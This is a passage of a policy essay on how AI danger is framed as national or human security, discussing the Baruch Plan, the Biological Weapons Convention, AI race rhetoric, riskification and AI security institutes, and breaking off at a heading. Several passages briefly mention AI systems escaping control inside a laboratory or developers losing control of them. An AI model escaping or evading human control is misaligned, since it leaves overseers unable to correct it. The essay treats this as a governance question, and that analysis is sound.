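The United Nations General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission on atomic energy. In March, an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main technical thinker, published a plan. The committee did not think inspectors could police national atomic programmes, because power stations and bombs depend on the same mines and plants until a late stage. It proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. If a country then seized a plant, the others would know what it was doing and have time to respond.

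Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan, told the commission in June that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He had also made the terms stricter, so that a country that broke the rules would face punishment and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working.

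Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and would discuss control at the same time or afterwards. The Soviet Union would keep its veto. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. In July, with the talks under way, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll, and on 1 August Truman signed a law that made it a crime to share atomic secrets even with allies.

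The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, where it needed Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

All three of Sears's conditions worked against international control. The American monopoly on the bomb was temporary, and both governments knew it. The scientists who wanted international control had prestige but no votes in Congress, while their opponents could point to Soviet spying. As for the leaders, *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears's work, treats the bomb as a case of disagreement about whether the threat was existential. Its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, describes Truman as only half persuaded and says Stalin seems never to have considered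 international control.

That last point limits what anyone can learn from the case. If Stalin had already decided to build a bomb, better American terms or a more moving speech about humanity probably wouldn't have changed the outcome. The case shows that a plan to protect everyone failed because of national fears, but it doesn't show that the plan could have succeeded.

Lewis-Jones uses the lock-in argument to explain how protecting states from one another came to endanger the species. When a technology is new, people can still stop it but do not agree on how dangerous it is. By the time they agree, armies, budgets and alliances depend on it. Nuclear deterrence also seems to make major war less frequent while making the worst war far worse, and most of the harm may fall on people who are not yet born. Each generation can therefore find it reasonable to keep relying on deterrence.

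### Giving up biological weapons

Sears's second case, the effort to ban biological weapons, was more successful. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, without waiting for other countries to do the same. Britain had already proposed a treaty covering only biological weapons. The Soviet Union had insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time, but it dropped this condition in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction.

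Nixon's statement warned of global epidemics and harm to future generations, so he was claiming to protect humanity, among other things. Inside his government, the reasoning was more about national interest. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and germs were hard to control on a battlefield. A cheap weapon that could kill huge numbers of people would mostly help countries too poor to build a nuclear one, so the United States had good reason to discourage them from developing it.

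The two accounts that Sears contrasts therefore supported the same decision. A government protected everyone by doing what it thought was good for itself. It did so through an ordinary policy review and a treaty that the Senate could debate, and it needed no emergency powers.

But the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. The treaty provided for no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. "Partial success" seems the right description, because the convention ended the American programme and made biological weapons disreputable, but one of the great powers remained a serious danger for two decades.

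AI is only partly like the biological case. Nixon gave up weapons that his generals could do without, but governments and companies want capable AI for nearly everything, and the most dangerous systems may also be the most useful. They may still be willing to give up something narrower. For example, a government loses very little by refusing to release a model that helps amateurs make pathogens.

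### Does talk of a race create one?

The contest between nation and humanity also runs through public writing on AI, as *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* found in a set of twenty-five official, scientific and media texts. The best-known statement of the national side is Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. Futerman counted its words. "National security" appears 31 times and "humanity" six. Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly refers to the danger that AI poses to humanity, while three refer to an "existential race" with China. The scenario that most keeps Aschenbrenner up at night is one in which China or another adversary steals the weights of a model that can do AI research, just as AI progress is about to accelerate sharply. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it.)

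Word counts are crude evidence, because a person who cares about humanity may still write about national security to get officials to listen. Futerman allows for this. He thinks Aschenbrenner wants American values to shape the future for everyone's benefit, but he expects government readers to take away the simpler message that the United States must win.

Futerman's more serious charge is that the essay helps bring about the race it claims only to predict. Aschenbrenner estimates that the most advanced AI may need a vast government project. Futerman argues that no government would pay for one unless it believed the nation's survival was at stake, and that *Situational Awareness* supplies that belief. Once officials hold it, they will race even if no one is racing against them. A rival who sees the project will respond, and the response will seem to prove the officials right.

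Futerman expects officials who think supremacy is a matter of survival to treat safety measures, such as technical standards, evaluations and legal duties on companies, as distractions. He also doubts that a government could slow down later to use its lead for safety work, because it would have to persuade its own security agencies to stop being afraid after years of funding them on the basis of that fear.

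The United States has been wrong about a race before. From 1939, American physicists pressed for work on an atomic bomb because they feared a German one. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), point out that Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, when his advisers told him a bomb would take three to four years. The Manhattan Project continued past the end of the war. Futerman also cites the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians demanded more missiles to catch up with a Soviet lead that did not exist.

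Talk of an AI race has spread since Aschenbrenner wrote. In late 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches the full range of human abilities. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the story that a race is under way has taken hold in the United States, although China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The paper quotes President Trump's announcement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

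None of this proves that *Situational Awareness* had much influence. Sears had found governments treating AI as a means to national supremacy before the essay appeared, and Futerman was unsure how seriously anyone outside AI safety circles took its author, Aschenbrenner. The evidence is much stronger for Futerman's general point that fear can start a race even when no opponent is racing than it is for blaming Aschenbrenner.

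Rendall and colleagues list three dangers in such a race: the United States could lose it, it could set off a war, and the winner could lose control of the system it builds. AI makes the danger of war worse because nobody can count it the way satellites count missile silos, so each side may misjudge its lead and both could enter a war expecting to win. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes how a country that is falling behind might see its rival's new system as a threat to its existence and attack before the rival can use it. A lead is also hard to keep if spies can copy the model's weights. Even a government that cares only about its own citizens therefore has reasons to avoid the race, which weakens the idea that national interest always favors speed.

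### The case for the national framing

Futerman's readers raised some good objections. One finished the essay without understanding why anyone would think a shared human framing was feasible for AI, which is an unusual technology and may not follow the pattern of earlier ones. Others saw that the national framing was dangerous but not what would replace it.

Futerman argues that halting the most advanced AI development is feasible, mostly by comparing it with climate change. A halt would directly affect a few companies, whereas cutting emissions affects almost everyone. Leading AI companies have publicly accepted that their products could cause human extinction, so they would find it awkward to deny the danger later, as oil companies denied global warming. Because superintelligence does not exist yet, neither side would have to give up a weapon it already holds, which was the obstacle in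 1946.

His last argument is the strongest, but it weakens over time because governments and companies already have models they would hate to lose, and each new model gives them more to protect. His argument about company statements is less convincing, because a company head can sincerely say that AI might kill everyone and then conclude that a responsible company should build it first.

Another reader had come to agree with Aschenbrenner for political reasons. The reader argued that opposition to any sensible measure seemed overwhelming, that some Republicans associated AI safety with the left, and that national security officials might be the only people with enough influence to change that. Futerman replied that despair about the appeal to protect humanity was no reason to adopt the appeal to protect the nation, since ordinary regulation was still available and had a better record. That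 answer is fair only where ordinary regulation can pass. If a legislature rejects every AI testing bill that does not mention China, advocates who refuse to mention China may get no testing at all.

The deepest disagreement is over the purpose of a lead in AI. One reader pointed out that Aschenbrenner thinks researchers can probably solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, within months. On that view, racing early would leave time for testing later, because a country one or two years ahead could stop and spend six months on safety, which a lead of one or two months would not allow.

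If the problem takes decades to solve, this plan fails even if everything else goes well. If it takes months, the plan still depends on the government using its lead to pause. A president who had said for years that the nation's survival depended on staying ahead would have to order a halt. That is possible, but the Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left on grounds of conscience when it became clear that Germany had no bomb.

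### What nuclear analogies get wrong

Both sides of this argument often compare AI to nuclear weapons. People who want restraint compare the risk of extinction from AI to nuclear war and propose an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. People who want speed call for a new Manhattan Project, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Someone who accepts the nuclear comparison as a reason for restraint has also accepted most of the argument for speed.

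In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) examines where the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons breaks down, starting with who makes the decisions. The American president alone can order a nuclear launch. The heads of frontier AI companies also make decisions largely on their own, and those decisions could eventually harm millions of people. Gibbons thinks the analogy is useful up to this point because it draws attention to how much depends on a few individuals. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and most Americans are uncomfortable with leaving that decision to one person.

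AI differs from nuclear weapons, however, in how the harm occurs. A missile does its damage within about half an hour of the order, whereas releasing an AI model does no comparable damage in itself. The damage comes later, if at all, when other people use the model to attack power grids or design a pathogen, for example. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve.

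Safety review for AI therefore has a different job from nuclear command and control, which exists to ensure that only the right person can order a launch and that nobody fires by accident. An AI model needs to be tested before release for what it could do in strangers' hands. The president's launch authority is built for speed, and its defenders say that a slow decision could come too late to matter. A company head deciding whether to release a model normally has no attack to respond to and can wait for test results. Gibbons's own conclusion is that the government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is close to the opposite of what people usually mean by a Manhattan Project.

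Her point about downstream harm fits the public release of models better than a system that escapes control inside a laboratory. The danger from such a system begins before any release, so a review just before release would come too late.

### Who would speak for humanity?

Sears would have welcomed a successful macrosecuritization of AI, in which the great powers agreed that the technology threatened humanity and called for extraordinary measures. In a 2020 article, he proposed "existential security", a policy framework in which humankind replaces the state as the thing to protect. In *Existential security*, an essay written after Sears's death, Hobson and Corry (2023) respect the proposal but worry about where it leads.

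Hobson and Corry ask who counts as humanity. People who spoke for civilization have often excluded others as savages. Even a definition that includes everyone hides large differences, since some groups do far more than others to create extreme risks and some are far more exposed to them. Somebody has to decide what humanity needs and how to protect it, and Hobson and Corry expect this to be whoever is already powerful. In their words, the result could be "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

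Vuori argues that a leader who invokes national security openly names whose interest is at stake, so foreigners can discount the claim accordingly. Claims about global security often appear to have no author and to serve no particular interest, so people can use them to advance their own interests without seeming to. An American proposal to limit advanced AI for humanity's sake might also preserve an American lead, and Chinese officials would certainly notice. The same objection could have been made to the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy.

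Hobson and Corry also extend Wæver's doubts about environmental security to the whole planet, arguing that the word "security" may bring with it the habits of sovereign states, including emergency powers. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which considers worldwide surveillance as a defence against technologies that would let a few people destroy civilization. Almost any measure can look proportionate if a whole species is at stake.

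Some writers accept this consequence. Lewis-Jones argues that an effective world government with a monopoly on nuclear force may be morally required, because states that threaten each other with annihilation will not otherwise stop. Hobson and Corry's warning applies to that proposal and to the 1946 plan, under which a single authority would have owned the world's uranium mines.

This argument has less force against the Biological Weapons Convention. States promised to give up their own weapons through their own laws, and no global authority took charge of the world's laboratories. This left enforcement weak, as the Soviet programme showed. Catching violators requires inspectors with real powers, and the more power inspectors have, the more reason there is to ask who controls them. For AI, states have to choose how much intrusion to accept. A country might well accept foreign inspectors in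 its data centres but not a global body that decides which research is allowed.

The biological case also supports a more general reply to Sears and Futerman, that protecting a nation does not always conflict with protecting humanity. In Vuori's account of macrosecuritization, the security of different groups can be linked positively or negatively. The link is positive when protecting one state also makes others safer, as when the United States destroyed its biological weapons, and negative when protecting one state looks dangerous to others, as with a larger nuclear arsenal.

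*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which argues that national security is the most effective framework for dealing with AI, recommends some measures that protect humanity and others that protect one nation. Tracking advanced AI chips and stopping smugglers from passing them to terrorists makes almost everyone safer, while manufacturing those chips at home mainly strengthens one country. Threats to sabotage a rival's dangerous AI project are harder to classify, because they might discourage a reckless race, but a rival might treat an act of sabotage as the start of a war. Futerman supports better protection of model weights against theft, though he thinks governments can arrange it through ordinary politics.

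Safety review can be a positive link as well. An American test of whether a model helps people make a pathogen also protects people in Shanghai, and it serves American interests even if China does nothing. The link breaks when officials equate AI leadership with national security, which according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) creates a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation. How officials define national security matters more than whether they use the word "security", because defining it as protection from dangerous models gives them a reason to insist on the test, while defining it as staying ahead of China gives them a reason to waive it.

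## Speaking of a threat or of a risk

Two people can agree that humanity needs protection from dangerous AI models and still describe the danger differently. One describes an enemy to defeat, saying that terrorists are about to use a model to make a pathogen and that somebody has to stop them. The other describes a condition that will last as long as there are capable models with weak safeguards. This person says that such models make an attack more likely every year, so developers should test each model before release.

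*Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) introduced the term *riskification* for speaking of a danger as a risk rather than a threat. Threat language describes direct causes of harm, while risk language describes the conditions that make harm possible. Corry calls the resulting politics "second-order" security because it acts on those conditions through long-term precaution.

Corry was answering scholars who thought that risk had become the new security. They argued that talk of risk let governments make exceptional measures permanent and extend them to hypothetical dangers. Corry agreed that risk politics has dangers but argued that it follows its own rules, and he reread studies of climate change as a security issue to show the difference. Some later writers instead treat riskification as a mild form of securitization. Corry's distinction between the two is more useful for thinking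 about safety review, because a person can ask for routine testing without asking anyone to break a rule.

### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

In *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (2023), Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues looked for threat and risk language in the climate policies of Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Mónica Ulloa Ruiz and Guillem Bas adapted that framework to AI, with ordinary politics as a third category.

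| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How speakers describe the danger | Something will directly harm an object whose survival is at stake | Conditions exist that could lead to harm | A problem that people can measure, adjust and bargain over |
| What action they call for | Defence against the threat | Better management and more resilience | The best balance between this goal and others |
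| What they can justify | Secrecy and unconstrained action in the name of survival | Precautions and safety margins | Trade-offs, such as accepting some danger to save money |

A proposal to test AI models could fit any of these columns. Officials who see a threat might test a model in secret to learn what an enemy could do with it. Officials who see a risk would test every model above a certain level of ability and leave a safety margin for what the tests miss. In ordinary politics, legislators would weigh the harm that a two-month test prevents against the drawbacks of the delay, and they might settle for a shorter test.

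Dutch flood policy is an example of a long-term response to a danger that nobody expects to eliminate. After two river floods in the 1990s, the Netherlands eventually created a Delta Law, a commissioner to run the flood programme and a fund of about €1.25 billion a year until 2032. *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens* (2023), which draws on 19 policy documents and seven interviews, found signs of riskification in policy on water but not in policy on heat or drought. Heat can kill people too, so the way officials speak about a danger depends partly on a country's history with it.

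### Safety review without an emergency

In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred Americans. Congress passed a law the next year requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The deaths made the bill urgent, but the result was an ordinary statute, and regulators have since rejected many drugs without claiming that the nation's survival was at stake.

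Aviation authorities also certify each new type of airliner before it carries passengers. In March 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX had killed 346 people, regulators around the world used existing powers to ground it within days. A measure can therefore be urgent without being extraordinary in the sense securitization theorists use.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas make the same comparison for AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas think such duties fit easily within normal politics because drug and aircraft makers already have them. The order's legal basis was less ordinary, however. Congress had passed no law on the subject, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute.

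They think securitization would probably become necessary before a government or an international agency could register, monitor and control every AI model above a certain capability. Aviation is a reason to doubt this, since governments register every airliner and license its pilots and mechanics under ordinary law. Control by an international agency would be a much bigger step, as the failure of the 1946 atomic plan suggests.

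Several places are already building ordinary reviews. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* cites the Shanghai AI Lab, which requires tests for extreme dangers before release, and the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models.

### Twenty-five texts about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas studied the language Americans use about AI by collecting twenty-five "speech acts" from government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, and the press. Each text had to be a legitimate statement of its kind, such as an official document, from someone with the authority or influence to shape public debate. For the government texts, they searched executive departments' websites for documents that explicitly discussed AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, and they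 kept documents that contradicted one another. The scientific texts came from research organizations, think tanks and influential individuals, and the press articles came mainly from CNN and the *New York Times*.

They then marked passages with thirty codes, or labels, such as "risk", "regulation" and "adversary". They took most of the codes from securitization theory and added others after a first reading. Software counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. "Security" was the most common code, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135, while "threat" had only 383.

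The code "regulation" appeared together with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" seven times and with "adversary" once. "Militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic". "Catastrophic" appeared with "control" 41 times and with "regulation" 19 times. In these texts, people who spoke of catastrophe tended to speak of controlling AI, while people who spoke of adversaries tended to speak of military uses. The numbers are small, but they are evidence against the idea that talk of catastrophe automatically leads to talk of war.

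The clearest contrast was between two official documents. In Biden's order, "regulation" made up 20.32 per cent of all codings and "militarization" 1.60 per cent. In the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that Congress created to advise it and the president, "regulation" made up 3.34 per cent and "militarization" 10.67 per cent. The coders also counted 696 references to China in the commission's report.

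Ulloa Ruiz and Bas suggest that institutions explain the difference, because a national security commission's job is to look for threats, while the White House has many other jobs. They also consider party politics, since most of the threat-based texts date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call the evidence for this inconclusive, and one of Trump's orders, on trustworthy AI in government, leans towards risk. ChatGPT also appeared between the two documents and gave Biden's officials new problems to regulate. Comparing two texts can't separate these explanations.

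A third document shows a weakness in the coding. "Militarization" made up 43.7 per cent of the codings in a 2020 report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, far more than in the commission's report. The Service's report used so many military words because its subject was military AI. A researcher who relied on the percentages would choose this report as the strongest example of threat language, even though the Service explains subjects to members of Congress and does not recommend policies.

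Most of the texts by scientists and technical experts spoke for humanity and called for action across borders. Even articles that rejected the idea of an AI catastrophe treated people in general as needing protection from lesser harms. The exceptions, which spoke for one country or bloc, included Aschenbrenner's essay and Project 2025, a policy agenda from conservative American organizations.

The choice of texts probably helped produce this result. Three of the scientific texts were statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists meet, and scientists from rival countries are very unlikely to sign a joint statement saying that one of those countries must win. The study describes its scientific sources as based in the United States and credits these statements to the Center for AI Safety, an American organization, but Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global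 Public Good* names a different organizer, the Safe AI Forum.

The government documents had to mention security, risk or threats to be included, so the study can't show how much of Washington's talk about AI takes this form. Its newest texts date from 2024, before Trump's second term. Counting words in a speech also doesn't show whether an audience accepted it. The study is good evidence that several ways of speaking about AI coexisted in American public life, but much weaker evidence about which of them persuaded anyone with power.

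### The sentence about extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement. It opens with "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas classify the statement as threat language used on behalf of humanity. They reason that extinction is an existential threat, that the signatories call for urgent action, and that governments have historically treated dangers such as nuclear war as grounds for exceptional measures.

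The wording only partly supports them. The sentence uses the word "risk" twice and never mentions a "threat". A government can make something a priority by giving it money and staff. The signatories made a claim about survival, which is the first half of a securitizing move. They left out the second half, since they named no enemy, deadline or exceptional measure and did not say that ordinary rules had failed.

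It doesn't fit Corry's idea of riskification very well either, because it mentions no conditions that anyone could manage. It also isn't a risk in the sense an insurer would use. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers for *AI going rogue?*, point out that analysts usually measure a risk by multiplying the size of a loss by its probability. For extinction, the result depends almost entirely on the probability, which nobody can work out from past cases. If extinction would kill all eight billion people now alive, a chance of one in ten thousand gives an expected loss of 800,000 lives, and a chance of one in ten million gives 800. People who disagree that widely about the probability will also disagree about how much testing is worth paying for.

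Bareis and colleagues think much of this literature is speculative. They want researchers to focus less on the worst possible outcome and more on how companies and institutions build AI into society, a focus close to Corry's interest in the conditions for harm. They searched for papers in September 2024, so their criticism applies to arguments made before the much more capable systems of 2026. Researchers can now test some claims about dangerous abilities directly, though the probability of extinction remains a matter of judgment.

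How people used the statement is better evidence of its political effect than its grammar is. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its warning about extinction to the European Parliament, and the European Union later completed its AI Act through the usual legislative process. The Center for AI Safety helped draft a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety testing and made companies legally liable. Bareis and colleagues call the bill's framing alarmist, but its supporters also took it through the legislature, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

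An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, published two months before the extinction statement, is a better candidate for threat language. It warned of losing "control of our civilization" and asked AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems immediately for six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the developers would not. A moratorium would have been an extraordinary measure if a president had decreed it, but not if a legislature had voted for it.

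Climate politics offers some reassurance about alarming language. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012) found that apocalyptic images of climate change rarely led to exceptional measures and mostly helped to advance routine risk management. It also argued that the larger fear makes this routine work legitimate. By that reasoning, frightening language about AI could help to pass a routine testing law. But many officials believe they can reduce the danger from AI by building the strongest system first, whereas no country believes it can escape climate change by burning the most coal. The comparison is therefore weakest in the cases where governments are most likely to waive normal rules.

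### Existential risk and an ordinary request

The International Dialogues on AI Safety combine a similar warning with a list of things to do. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, says the first meeting took place at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023 and the second in Beijing in March 2024. Participants have included Hinton, Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao.

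After the first meeting, the scientists warned of "unacceptable risks to humanity" in a statement that appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. They asked for public and private investment in safety research and called on governments to rein in reckless competition. In Beijing they went further and spoke of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". In the same statement, they said that technical research and prudent international governance could deal with most of the danger and still let people enjoy the benefits. They also proposed red lines for AI development.

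Ulloa Ruiz and Bas therefore classify these statements as speaking of a risk. The scientists' statements and the extinction statement both name humanity as the thing in danger, so the classification depends on the remedy. The scientists had several paragraphs to describe a remedy, while the Center for AI Safety had chosen to publish a single sentence that people with different remedies could sign.

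At the third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, participants looked for ways to enforce the red lines. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) lists emergency preparedness as the first of their three proposals, on the grounds that dangers from advanced AI might emerge at any time. The other two, set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), were a framework for assuring safety that included independent audits, and independent research into how to verify safety claims.

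Emergency planning is usually routine. Hospitals write plans for train crashes, and a legislature can decide in advance who may shut down a data centre, for how long, and which court can review the decision. Such a plan limits what officials may improvise later. A badly written plan could instead let them suspend tests whenever they declared a crisis, so a request for preparedness is safest when it specifies those limits.

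An official looking for a reason to waive a test would find the extinction statement easier to use than the Venice one. The official could, without contradicting the text, quote its warning and add that only an American lead can contain the danger. To use the Venice statement the same way, the official would have to leave out the scientists' request for independent audits. People do quote selectively, but critics could point to the omission.

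### What risk language can justify

Risk language also has a bad record. In *Governing terrorism through risk*, Aradau and van Munster (2007) studied how governments used it after the September 2001 attacks. Insurers normally sort people into groups and use past losses to estimate future ones. This method did not fit terrorism well, because the damage might be irreparable and nobody could calculate the odds. Governments turned to precaution, an idea from 1970s German environmental law for acting before the science is certain.

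According to Aradau and van Munster, officials who took a precautionary approach to terrorism treated any level of risk as unacceptable, planned for the worst case, assumed that the damage would be serious and irreversible, and expected suspects to prove that they were harmless. Decisions moved from courts, which are slow and require evidence, to administrators. They write that it hardly mattered whether the evidence against suspects in London's Belmarsh prison was a pair of boots donated to Chechen rebels or something more serious.

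Surveillance also spread. Police can watch a suspicious group if they know which group to suspect, but the official report on the London bombings of July 2005 found nothing that had marked out the four attackers. If anyone might be the next attacker, precaution gives a reason to watch everyone. Aradau and van Munster count identity cards and random searches among the results. Exceptional decisions and everyday police routines developed together, which makes Corry's distinction between threat and risk look less clear in practice than in theory.

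Safety review also shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which has to show that its model is safe before releasing it. That seems much easier to defend than the detentions at Belmarsh. A company that fails a test loses time and money, it usually knows what the test measures, and it can appeal. The comparison with counter-terrorism is more worrying once a dangerous model is widely available. A government that can't tell which of several million users will misuse it has the same reason to monitor all of them, including their private conversations with the model.

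Precaution can also support the other side of the argument. *Precaution against terrorism* describes how the United States adopted a strategy of attacking possible enemies before their threat was imminent and required "rogue" states to show that they had no weapons of mass destruction. It warns that any action against one risk can create others. An official might decide that the worst case is a rival state having the first superintelligent system, and ask the testers to prove that a two-month delay is harmless. They could not, so the official would grant a waiver while speaking only of risk.

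Precautions against a risk may never end, because the risk never quite goes away. The Dutch study quotes a description of life under climate risk as "a less extreme but permanent or indefinite state of emergency". In *Riskification and the production of threat*, Aanonsen and Augestad Knudsen describe risk profiling as the default way of governing security in cybersecurity and counter-terrorism. One of their cases is Prevent, a British programme meant to stop people becoming terrorists. Since 2015 an ordinary statute has required schools and health services to take part, so teachers and nurses now look for signs of danger as a normal part of their job.

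Ulloa Ruiz and Bas acknowledge that risk language can create a diffuse, constant insecurity and lead people to police themselves. They still prefer it to threat language, because it leaves more room for cooperation between countries, and they hope that AI will in time become a matter of ordinary politics. They base this hope on securitization theory and on what happened with other issues, not on evidence from their twenty-five texts.

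Local climate policy gives some reason for doubt. Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024), in *Variations of riskification*, compared how four cities in the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway prepare for floods and other effects of climate change. The cities differed in many ways, but in all of them risk language turned a political subject into a technical one. Specialists measured and modelled the hazards, wider social questions received less attention, and the work had little urgency. In their study of national policies, Rhinard and colleagues found that officials presented this kind of security policy as "business as usual".

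A technical approach to AI would have benefits, because few members of the public can judge whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge is any good. But specialists would also set the thresholds that decide which models need testing. A regulator could raise a threshold in a technical annex, on the advice of a committee that nobody outside the field had heard of, and a class of models would escape review without anyone having to sign a waiver.

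## What governments have done in the name of AI security

The Chinese government described AI as a security matter years before American officials forced a company to withdraw a model. *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) examines official Chinese statements and concludes that the central government was securitizing AI to mobilize people at home.

In Zeng's account, China's central government is the securitizing actor. It wants its audience of local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public to work towards its AI goals. Old anxieties about foreign technology make the message easier to accept, as do rivalry with the United States and the government's concern for the security of its own rule. The extraordinary measure is harder to identify, because a province breaks no rule by spending more on AI after Beijing calls it vital to security. Zeng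 thinks the campaign helped to convince people in China but could make the country's AI industry more inward-looking and damage its hopes of leading the world.

Zeng (2025) argues in *ChatGPT as a security threat* that after ChatGPT's success, Chinese officials feared losing ground to the United States and also saw a danger to the regime and its ideology. They responded with generative AI rules that took effect in August 2023. These require companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Here, a security claim led to review before release, although the reviewers look largely for forbidden political content.

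Some Chinese institutions now also describe AI governance as a concern for all of humanity. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the country's AI safety institute, which calls AI governance "vital to the future of humanity". Such statements don't yet amount to action, and MIRI, an American research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has an obvious interest in finding them.

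### Two American proposals from 2024

In March 2024 Gladstone AI, a small company, published a report that the US State Department had commissioned in 2022. The company had interviewed more than 200 people, some of them at leading AI companies. It warned that people could use advanced AI as a weapon and that developers could lose control of it, which in the worst case might mean human extinction. It recommended a new agency to license the training of powerful models, a legal limit on the computing power used for training, and emergency powers for dangers that moved too fast for ordinary regulation.

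The report was a full securitizing move, but it did not result in securitization. The State Department said the report did not represent its views, and Congress passed no law to enact the report's recommendations.

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) also presented loss of control as a national security emergency, but they asked for much less. In their main scenario, a company's tests show that a new model has dangerous abilities. Its managers use the model to do AI research anyway because they fear a less careful competitor will overtake them. Wasil and colleagues recommend inspectors inside AI companies, a staffed hotline, regular drills, and triggers agreed in advance for emergency plans. A legislature could provide all of this without suspending normal rules.

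The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission used national security to argue for developing AI faster. In November 2024, it made an AI Manhattan Project its first recommendation. It also wanted the Defense Department to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, so that manufacturers would have to fill those orders before others.

Gladstone proposed emergency powers that could stop dangerous training, and eight months later the commission called for something close to wartime priority for the most ambitious training. Congress did not create the commission's programme either. In November 2025 President Trump started the Genesis Mission, which he compared in urgency to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI in scientific research.

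### Institutes for security

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. According to LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, the British institute's focus still includes the danger that people could lose control of AI systems.

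The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The new name included neither "safety" nor "security", although the centre's new duties included testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and assessing foreign AI systems. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained at the time that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. A year later, he himself restricted two American models on national security grounds.

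Germany followed the British example on 8 June 2026, when its National Security Council approved an AI Security Institute. The institute began as a small core drawing on two existing agencies, with the federal cybersecurity office covering security and the network regulator covering safety. The council's decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, but a government official has since suggested a broader role. German industry groups want the institute to have no regulatory powers, because developers may not hand over an unreleased model to an institute that could later use its findings against them.

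None of these three governments broke a rule by setting up or renaming an institute. Leicht's looser sense of securitization, a transfer of control to security agencies, fits Germany best because a security council made the decision there, but the German institute will only advise. It may also lead to more testing, since Germany had no such institute before and a finance ministry will often fund security more readily than safety. The British institute has about £66 million a year. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, which the think tank considers too little for systematic testing.

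### The order of 2 June

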